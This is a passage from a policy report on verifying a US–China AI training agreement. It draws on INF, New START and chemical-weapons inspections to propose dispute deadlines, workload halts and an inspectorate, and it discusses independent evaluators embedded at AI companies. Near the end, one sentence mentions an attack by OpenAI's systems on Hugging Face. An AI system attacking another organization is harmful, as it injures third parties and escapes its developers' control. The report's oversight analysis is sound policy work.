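Compensation from the company's own government is more realistic. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An AI company would still struggle to prove its loss. If a Chinese competitor began using the same training method a year after an inspection, the company would have to show that the competitor had not discovered it independently.

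### Chinese secrecy law and earlier inspections in China

The main legal obstacle in China is secrecy law. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. China widened its definition of espionage in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data related to national security, and tightened its state-secrets law in 2024. An engineer who showed a cluster's job log to an American inspector could therefore be prosecuted.

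Beijing could remove this risk by approving the disclosure, so these laws would stop inspections only if it wanted them to. But officials might declare a record secret after inspectors had asked for it. To prevent this, the agreement could list the records that inspectors may see, and both governments could clear them before the first visit. The United States would need a similar list, because American clusters may also run classified work.

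China has already let foreign inspectors examine sensitive records. For more than a decade, it prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, from inspecting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed a protocol that gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms and audits to inspect, and allowed it to see complete, unredacted audit papers and interview the firms' staff. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

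The protocol shows that Beijing can make an exception to its secrecy rules when it has enough to gain, but it has clear limits as a model for AI. It gave China no matching right to inspect in the United States, and the inspectors read documents in Hong Kong without having to enter a sensitive facility. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A government could similarly weaken an AI agreement by moving its most sensitive work out of declared clusters before inspections began.

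American export officers have also visited Chinese companies to check that goods bought under US export rules are in the right place and being used as promised. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Commerce Ministry arranges these visits and accompanies the officers. This is close to what chip inspectors would do, but the visits can take weeks to arrange. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would put buyers on a restricted list if their government blocked a check for 60 days. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese organizations off the list. The arrangement also depends on American leverage, and it would be a poor argument for surprise visits between equals.

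The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent for reciprocity. China joined in 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of inspections under the same rules that apply to the United States. The inspectors work for an international organization in The Hague, which makes their visits easier to accept than visits by American officials would be. However, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the precedent covers only routine visits to declared sites.

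China also has reason to distrust American suspicions. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, Saudi officials and American advisers searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found none. The United States refused to apologize. An agreement that let one government demand an inspection based on secret intelligence would need to give the other some remedy when the intelligence was wrong.

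### What Chinese experts think of reciprocity

Chinese specialists who favor cooperation on AI mostly recommend starting with something easier than inspections. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, collects several of their views. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity the first principle of cooperation. For Cai, this means that both countries share methods for testing models and reporting accidents, and that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify controls on ordinary civilian AI and cloud services.

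Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a shared vocabulary for risks. Xiao's colleague Sun (2026) addresses verification more directly in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, writing that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be hard to achieve in the near term. He adds that verification problems and a lack of trust further complicate the talks, and recommends working first in less sensitive areas.

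None of them proposes or rejects reciprocal inspection of commercial data centers. The clearest sign of Chinese interest in verification is the joint paper by Shih and colleagues, which also discusses how the two countries might research verification that both would trust. If Chinese engineers helped design the monitoring devices, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the monitoring as an American framework.

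Some American experts are just as cautious. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He recommends that each country improve safety for its own reasons while sharing some testing methods and explaining what it is doing. He also opposes loosening chip export controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, which would rule out the kind of leverage that helped open Chinese audit records. He accepts that his modest approach may not be enough if the technology advances quickly.

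### Data centers in third countries

Some of the important clusters would be outside both countries. INF negotiators had a similar problem, because all nine American missile bases were in Western Europe and some Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Kokeyev and Androsov recall that the Americans reacted very badly when the Soviets first proposed inspections at every foreign site where the missiles might be.

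The United States solved the problem by signing a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty. In Richter's account, the five countries took on no duties under INF itself, and the United States remained responsible for compliance. They agreed to let Soviet inspectors in and to keep an office open around the clock to receive notices. They had 90 minutes to approve an inspection team's flight plan. They chose the route to the base but had to get the team there within the usual nine hours, and they could send their own escorts. The Soviet Union made agreements with its two allies, and each superpower exchanged formal notes with the other's hosts.

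INF did not cover missiles owned by US allies. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, whose nuclear warheads were under American control, and the Soviet Union wanted them eliminated. The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August 1987 by promising to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. INF inspectors never verified that he did so, because his promise was outside the treaty.

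A data center owned by an American company in the Persian Gulf would resemble an American base in West Germany. The United States could declare it, and the host country could agree to admit Chinese inspectors. A data center in Malaysia that belongs to a local company and rents its accelerators to a Chinese developer would be more like the Pershing IAs. Neither superpower would own it, and the Malaysian government would have no obligation to open it to inspectors.

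To cover such sites, the agreement could make each side responsible for the computing its companies use, wherever the chips are. A Chinese or American developer could then rent a large foreign cluster only if the cluster's owner and host country had accepted inspections. This rule would be fairly easy to apply to large, long-term rentals, but much harder to apply to a developer that rented smaller amounts from many suppliers through companies registered elsewhere.

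The United States already has some power over these sites because many of them use American chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These licenses could produce useful records of who rents what, and the United States could make inspection a condition of them.

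China has no equivalent power over the foreign data centers that American companies use, so a system based on American licenses would not be reciprocal. It would also closely resemble what Cai says China would reject. Host governments could make the arrangement more balanced by requiring the same access for both sides' inspectors before approving a large data center. Their main reason to agree would be commercial, since a host that refused would lose American and Chinese customers.

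## Handling disputes, refusals and suspension

A host that has agreed to inspections can still argue with the inspectors at the gate, turn a team away or stop cooperating. All of this happened under the missile treaties. Washington and Moscow settled a dispute at Votkinsk within a month, but never resolved their later disputes over a Russian cruise missile and the New START inspections.

### Three unscanned railcars at Votkinsk

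The long delay over CargoScan, the X-ray machine at the Votkinsk gate, ended in a confrontation. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. Soviet officials raised concerns about tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety, according to a chapter of Harahan's history republished by FAS. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at the plant, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets also worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal design details. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a recent memorandum already authorized the machine.

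On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured the missile by hand and asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to park the car in a building inside the American compound, where both watched it for eight days while their governments talked. The Soviet Defense Ministry fined the plant for late deliveries, and Lifflander remembers the Soviets asking, half-jokingly, for help with a $27,000 bill.

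On 9 March plant officials announced that the car was leaving and that others would follow it unscanned. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States a treaty right, ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister. They opened it, and the inspectors saw three stages, which suggested that the missile was a permitted SS-25. Two more missile cars left that day after only a manual inspection.

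Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. Over five days, the experts agreed on changes to the procedures that met the Soviet concerns but still let the machine serve its purpose under the memorandum. By the end of March it was scanning departing railcars. Lifflander writes that Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

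The open canister was good evidence about one missile, but measurements alone could not show that the other two were SS-25s. The United States could accept that uncertainty because two missiles would hardly have changed the military balance. It also helped that a stored missile stays the same while diplomats argue about it.

### How the INF commission made rules

The memorandum that Peterson cited came from the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's standing two-party body. Its job was to resolve compliance questions and make the treaty work better, and it first met in Geneva on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty entered into force. According to another chapter of Harahan's history, also republished by FAS, the two chief representatives took turns presiding and could set up working groups of experts; discussions were confidential, but documents recording the results were public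 unless both sides agreed otherwise.

Inspectors started work under provisional procedures that the two sides had drafted that spring, and made more than 200 inspections while the commission was still negotiating its rules. On 21 December 1989 the commission completed a memorandum with six annexes, covering inspection notices, equipment, transport, housing and meals. The memorandum also refined the routines at Votkinsk and Magna and made them binding. Later amendments added to it, so the resolution of a dispute between inspectors and escorts at one site could become a written rule for both countries.

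This took 18 months, and the CargoScan dispute began only ten weeks later. Peterson could cite a detailed rule, but the Soviets still did not agree that the machine was ready. The commission had no casting vote, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments wanted to.

New START's equivalent, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year and hold a requested session within 45 days of the proposed date. It had met 19 times by February 2023.

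### The cruise missile that inspectors never saw

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, before the appearance of the 9M729, the ground-launched cruise missile that led to the treaty's end. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. The treaty's commission discussed the missile in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress, and by the second meeting Russia had reportedly deployed it.

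The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved. Russia denied testing the missile to a banned range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the American case, which relied on two tests that did not look like violations separately. Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which INF allowed for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher.

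Russia invited foreign military attachés to view the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019 and gave its range as 480 kilometers. American officials stayed away because no one could determine the missile's range by looking at it on display. Russia's main complaint was that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. President Trump also objected that China could build such missiles freely. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August.

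More inspections might have revealed part of this. If INF's ten visits a year had continued, and Russia had based the missile at a listed site, inspectors could have photographed an unfamiliar launcher and measured a canister that matched no declared type. But they had no right to visit an unlisted base. The resident monitors were stationed outside Votkinsk, while the missile came from Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. Even an inspector beside the missile would have had trouble showing its range, except perhaps by estimating its fuel capacity.

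A limit on training computation has the same weakness, because the size of a run, like the range of a missile, isn't visible in the hardware. An operator could also copy the trick with the two tests by splitting one forbidden run into several that each look legal. A commission should therefore be able to ask how a model's training began, and to add up the computation used in runs that started from one another's weights.

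### How New START's inspections ended

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed restarting them but could not agree on terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Within a day, Russia exempted all its facilities, citing a clause on temporary exemptions.

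*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account of the dispute, gives both sides' arguments. Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so only the United States could use its inspection rights. The United States replied that Russian inspectors were free to come. It also argued that the clause applied to specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had named none.

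The treaty's commission should have dealt with this dispute, but it had not met since October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). The two sides scheduled a session in Egypt for late November 2022, but Russia called it off days beforehand, blaming the state of relations with Washington, and let the 45-day limit pass. On 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation for refusing both the inspections and the session.

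President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) lists Russia's reasons. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use. It called American requests to visit its bases "openly cynical" because Ukraine had tried to strike those bases, with what Moscow saw as American help. Above all, it accused Washington of seeking Russia's strategic defeat, and said arms control could not be separated from that goal. The United States disputed every point and called the suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

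The United States answered with four countermeasures, described in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March it withheld its six-monthly data. From 1 June it also withheld notices about its missiles, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing data from missile test flights. It warned Russia in advance, offered to reverse each step and kept to the treaty's limits. An American official told reporters that Moscow "refused to change their current course" in the week before Washington announced the June steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

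By then neither side could check the other closely. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes the American assessment that Russia had committed no large-scale breach but might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number.

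New START was in force for 15 years, but no inspections took place for almost six of them. Michael Albertson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the treaty after its suspension as a "hollow shell" (Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*).

### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports the American reasons: Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, complained that New START had not addressed Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal.

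Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly also discussed a six-month informal understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, later blamed the treaty's end on an American wish to put stored warheads back on missiles, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). In August a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

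Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)).

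China's record matters more for an AI agreement. Chinese and American officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. That may be a sign of flexibility, but a single omission is weak evidence.

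An AI commission would be vulnerable to the same kind of quarrel. The agreement cannot force a government to attend meetings during a dispute over Taiwan, for example, but it can specify what happens if that government stays away.

### Diplomacy is slower than training

The sample cluster of 100,000 accelerators could do a lot of computing in the time these disputes took.

| Episode | Time taken | What the sample cluster could compute meanwhile |
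|---|---|---|
| The first railcar's wait at Votkinsk | 8 days | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The Votkinsk dispute, from the first refusal to routine scanning | About 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| New START's deadline for a commission session | 45 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Russia's refusal of an inspection to the American finding of a violation | 176 days | 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| First American complaints about the 9M729 to the first commission meeting on it | About 3 years | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

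The Votkinsk dispute was the quickest of the three to settle, but it still lasted long enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would finish before most officials in the other capital learned of the problem.

An AI agreement would therefore need procedures that start automatically. The ones suggested here are examples, and a government could also use any of them to delay its rival.

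### Deadlines

A commission could use a timetable like this:

| Time after an objection | Step |
|---|---|
| Within an hour | The team leader writes down the disputed fact. The operator saves its logs and a checkpoint of the model |
| 24 hours | The host explains the problem or offers other evidence from an agreed list |
| 3 days | Experts from both countries reach the site |
| 7 days | The commission meets, by video if travel is difficult |
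| 14 days | The commission records the question as settled or open. If it is open, the inspecting side may respond |

The video rule would remove one excuse, since visa problems and a pandemic both hindered inspections under New START. Inspectors would also need authority to act without waiting for instructions from their capital. Lifflander recalls that Washington had formally given the team at Votkinsk full power to make decisions.

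Two weeks is fast for diplomacy, but the cluster could still perform 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, about half of a 10^26 limit and 48 times a 10^24 limit. Deadlines alone therefore can't protect the agreement.

A host could also abuse the timetable by handing over a huge number of files on the thirteenth day. To discourage that, a question could count as open unless the host had answered it by the deadline. New START had a 45-day rule, but Russia faced no automatic consequence for breaking it. The inspecting side might raise dozens of questions to tie up the host's engineers, so the agreement could limit each side to, say, three open questions at a time.

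### Halting the disputed workload

The parked railcar suggests a better safeguard. The Soviets kept the missile, but nobody could use or alter it unobserved, so the Americans lost no evidence. A data center could similarly pause the disputed job and store its latest checkpoint under both sides' seals.

If only one job were paused, the rest of the cluster could keep serving customers, but the operator might restart the same job under another name. Inspectors would therefore have to check every large new job for as long as the pause lasted. Switching off the whole cluster would be easier to check but would cost about $67 million over two weeks, at the rental price assumed for the sample visit. Neither option would recover a copy of the weights the operator had already sent elsewhere.

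A right to halt work is also the easiest of these procedures to abuse. Three 14-day halts would stretch a 90-day training run to 132 days. A government that expected a lead of a few months to be decisive might fabricate suspicions to cause that delay.

Many alarms would be wrong even if nobody acted in bad faith. Suppose that one visit in 50 encounters a real breach, that inspectors notice it 80% of the time, and that innocent errors look like a breach in 5% of the other visits. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

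(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 25%

Three in four alarms would interrupt lawful work, so the first halt should be short, perhaps 72 hours, and continue beyond that only if the host fails to produce the agreed evidence.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has 12 hours to block a challenge inspection if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive. A two-party commission would deadlock on such a vote, because the accused side would always vote to block the inspection and the accuser never would. A small panel of neutral engineers could give an opinion within a day, although Washington might see that as a step toward the global governance it rejects.

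It might work better to discourage false alarms by requiring the accusing side to pause some of its own computing for as long as the halt lasted. Requiring the same number of chips from each country would hurt China more, because 100,000 accelerators would be 10% of its total in the earlier illustration but less than 2% of the American total. Pausing the same share of each country's chips would be fairer. But a penalty large enough to prevent every false alarm would also make a government hesitate to raise a real one, so the requirement might apply only after the accuser had already called one or two halts that year.

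### Substitute evidence

At Votkinsk, opening the canister could replace the scan because the treaty already gave inspectors the right to have canisters opened. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise list acceptable substitutes before any dispute arose. For example, a host that would not let inspectors read a job's logs could rerun a random sample of the job in the sealed room or release a full set of power readings for the chips involved. A host that refused to open a rack could disconnect it and leave it sealed until the commission had met.

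Each substitute has to resolve the question in dispute. Russia's display of the 9M729 missile did not, because the dispute was about the missile's range, which a display could not show. The inspecting side should therefore choose from the list of substitutes, and the host should be free to reject one option but not all of them.

Hosts might still prefer the substitute and refuse the normal check every time. A yearly limit on refusals would prevent that, and each refusal beyond the limit would count as a refused inspection. Inspectors could also abuse the list by inventing doubts to get a rerun that reveals more about a company's model than the log would have. No substitute should therefore reveal a kind of secret that the agreement protects elsewhere.

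### Graded responses to refusal

The American countermeasures of 2023 were careful and legal, but they had two weaknesses that an AI agreement should avoid. They came seven to ten months after Russia first refused an inspection, and they mostly consisted of withholding information because Russia had done so, which left both sides knowing less. That is tolerable when weapons take years to build, but with AI each government might quickly assume that the other had begun a secret training run.

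A better response would make refusal costly without cutting off the evidence.

| What the host does | Possible response | How a government might abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one record or rack | Substitute evidence within 24 hours | The inspecting side asks for secrets it expects the host to refuse |
| Refuses a visit to one site | Two extra visits, and no large training there until one takes place | The inspecting side picks a site during a real emergency |
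| Misses a commission session | Open questions count against the host, and halts continue | The accuser times its request for a political crisis |
| Exempts all its sites | The other side may exceed the limit by an agreed amount | A side that wants to leave provokes a refusal and blames its rival |

The last response is the riskiest, because each increase could prompt another until the limit no longer constrained either side. Without it, the compliant side could only stay bound alone or withdraw. New START let a party withdraw with three months' notice. That is long enough for a very large training run, so an AI agreement should keep inspections and halts in force throughout the notice period.

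The exemption clause needs tighter wording than New START's. It could require the host to name the site, the reason and an end date, and cap exemptions at 10% of a country's declared accelerators. It could also let exempt clusters serve customers but bar them from training large models. A government could still ignore these rules, as Russia ignored the 45-day rule, but it would find it harder to present a blanket refusal as a lawful exemption.

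Some measures should also outlast a suspension. When New START expired, Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, proposed that the United States and Russia keep missile launch notices, a pledge not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, a reduced set of notifications, and data exchanges twice a year. For AI, the equivalent might be chip totals every six months, notice of very large training runs, and the hourly log fingerprints, which don't require inspectors to travel. The AI incident channel set up in 2026 could carry the notices. A government could stop sending the fingerprints at any time, but the other side would know within an hour.

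## Building an inspectorate and rehearsing the inspections

Inspection procedures need trained people to carry them out. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, neither government had an organization that could inspect the other's missile bases or escort the other's inspectors at home, but each built one in less than seven months.

### How the United States built the On-Site Inspection Agency

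A task force of ten officers started planning the American inspection agency a week before the signing. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled that there was "no money" and "no people for a new agency", according to Harahan. The task force recommended putting the agency in the Pentagon, mainly because the government's arms control agency had only 188 employees and would have had to borrow staff from the Pentagon anyway. The arms control agency and the State Department objected, but each got to choose a deputy director. The FBI chose a third, to handle counterintelligence.

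Reagan ordered the agency's creation on 15 January 1988. Lajoie took charge on 1 February, and a week later about 40 staff reported to a vacant office in a Coast Guard building in Washington. Some experts thought inspections might begin as early as 1 May. Early estimates for the work were up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

By mid-March the agency had found 200 inspectors, including 20 team leaders, and 50 escorts. Lajoie knew there was no time for a full training program, so he interviewed every team leader himself and relied on their judgment. Most had at least 15 years of military service. Russian linguists and missile specialists had other jobs in the armed forces, and one naval officer worked to get them released. The task force had recommended using contractors at Votkinsk to keep the agency small, but Hughes won its contract only in June, so the agency's own staff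 watched the gate for the first six or seven weeks.

The agency was weakest in support work. Harahan describes it as seriously short of logistics staff, with 60- to 70-hour weeks the norm. Leasing aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year, so the Air Force flew the teams instead.

Mock inspections began in early April, after the linguists had finished an intensive Russian course. Larger exercises for both inspectors and escorts followed in the United States and Europe in April and May. Officers also visited every treaty site in the United States to check the official diagrams for mistakes before Soviet inspectors could find them.

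Meanwhile, Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, led three rounds of technical talks, each a week long, in Moscow, Washington and Vienna. They settled more than a hundred practical questions that the negotiators had left out of the treaty, such as aircraft call signs and whether inspectors could carry a compass. Nine disagreements about what the treaty meant went to more senior officials, and the US Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had resolved them in writing.

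The Soviet Union also had to improvise. Medvedev ran a new center in the Defense Ministry, which hired young language graduates to work with the Americans at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

The equipment took much longer to get ready than the inspectors did. CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, was still in development when the treaty authorized it, and it came into routine use more than two years later. An AI agreement should specify what inspectors may do until a promised device works.

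### The size and skills of an AI inspectorate

The first INF inspectors included officers who had served in missile units, but the people who know AI clusters best mostly work for the companies that build and run them. A team would need hardware engineers who can recognize an altered board, specialists in firmware, networks and power, someone who can analyze logs and draw random samples, and linguists who know the technical vocabulary in both languages. Many would come from competitors of the company they were inspecting, and some would want to return to their old employers. An inspectorate would therefore need rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, similar to those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets terms for outside evaluators.

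The basic tools are serial-number scanners, seals, current sensors and equipment for reading firmware. Inspectors would also need a reference collection of unaltered chips of every declared type to compare against the chips they inspect, just as the American team's 1989 radiation measurements of Soviet missiles provided a baseline for later inspections.

The visits themselves would take surprisingly few people. In the earlier illustration with 30 American sites and ten Chinese ones, American teams would make 20 visits a year and American escorts would host 40. Suppose each team has 20 people, since ten would struggle to finish the sample visit in a day, and each visit takes two weeks including preparation and the report:

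20 visits × 20 people × 2 weeks = 800 person-weeks

That is about 20 full-time inspectors, each working 40 weeks a year. If each visit by a Chinese team occupied 20 American escorts for a week, hosting would take another 20 full-time staff. Planners, translators, log analysts, laboratory staff and reserve teams might bring the total to 150.

Resident monitoring would require far more people. Stationing 30 monitors at each Chinese site would take 300 people, and the United States would have to host 900 Chinese monitors in return. The two governments would therefore probably limit resident teams to a few of the largest sites.

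The 1988 estimate works out to $300,000 a person, or about $840,000 in 2026 prices. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $126 million a year, roughly 4% of the price of the chips in the sample cluster. Recruitment is likely to be a bigger problem than the budget, because leading AI companies pay engineers far more than governments do.

### Who the inspectors should work for

The United States and the Soviet Union staffed INF inspections with government officers. Such officers can hold security clearances, speak for their country during a dispute and keep an inspection going when officials in their capital are asleep. But they may be spies, and few of them know how to examine an AI accelerator.

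A joint body would employ people from both countries. Brazil and Argentina set one up in 1991 to monitor their nuclear material, with each country's inspectors checking the other's plants. Such a body can give both governments the same findings, which leaves less room for arguing about the facts. But it would be slower to build, since the two sides would have to agree on every appointment, and a political quarrel could stop its work in both countries at once. Brazil and Argentina were already ending their nuclear rivalry when they created theirs, whereas the United States and China are not ending their rivalry over AI.

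Independent evaluators, already a small profession, are the third possibility. One nonprofit, AVERI, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Its founding framework defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A treaty would need the most demanding kind of audit, because the host might try to deceive the auditor. Independent evaluators have much of the right expertise, but neither government is likely to accept a nonprofit based in the other country as neutral.

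The Votkinsk arrangement, in which a few officers led a larger technical staff, looks like the best starting point. Each government would be responsible for its own team and could hire evaluators and engineers for the technical work.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice is at American AI companies. In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

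Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto what they published.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out conditions for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

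| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Company's control over publication | Can redact non-public information but not veto a report | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
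| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

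OpenAI's program drew criticism because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

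### Why a company's guest differs from a rival's inspector

When a company admits evaluators, it chooses them and can ask them to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to the company would disqualify an accountant. These are serious objections to calling METR a regulator, and they would be even more serious under a treaty, because inspectors need a right to enter when the host would prefer to keep them out.

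Secrets are also harder to protect when the inspectors come from a rival state. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions kept this evidence from the public but not from METR. Under a treaty, the inspectors would report to a government whose companies are among those developers, so the host would want to withhold the evidence from the people who need it to judge compliance. An evaluator who leaked a training method might also be sued, while a Chinese or American official who did so would probably be promoted.

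Warning a host about problems before reporting them would be dangerous in a treaty inspection, because the host could use the time to destroy the evidence. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, would give developers time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That makes sense for a security flaw, which publication might help someone exploit.

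Some of the terms would carry over well, though. Treaty inspectors could publish a list of the records they asked for and did not get, as Transluce plans to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Inspectors who heard something from an engineer could similarly ask the host government to confirm or deny it in writing, and a false answer would count as a separate violation.

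Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Inspectors checking a limit on training would want evidence from the whole training run for the same reason.

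### Starting at home

Governments could build up to binding inspections in four stages, each with a pass mark agreed beforehand. The stages and pass marks here are examples.

Each government would begin by inspecting clusters in its own country, which needs no agreement with the other side. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. At a data center, one team would hide chips or disguise a training run, and another would try to find the breach under the proposed rules. Afterwards, the people playing the rival's inspectors would list every company secret they had learned, and the company would judge how much harm their disclosure would do.

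The number of trials matters. Suppose deterrence requires a 75% chance of detection, as in the toy model's example. Inspectors also have to visit the right site, so their chance of finding a breach once they are there has to be at least that high. If it were only 75%, they would find 11 breaches in a row with a probability of

0.75^11 = 4%

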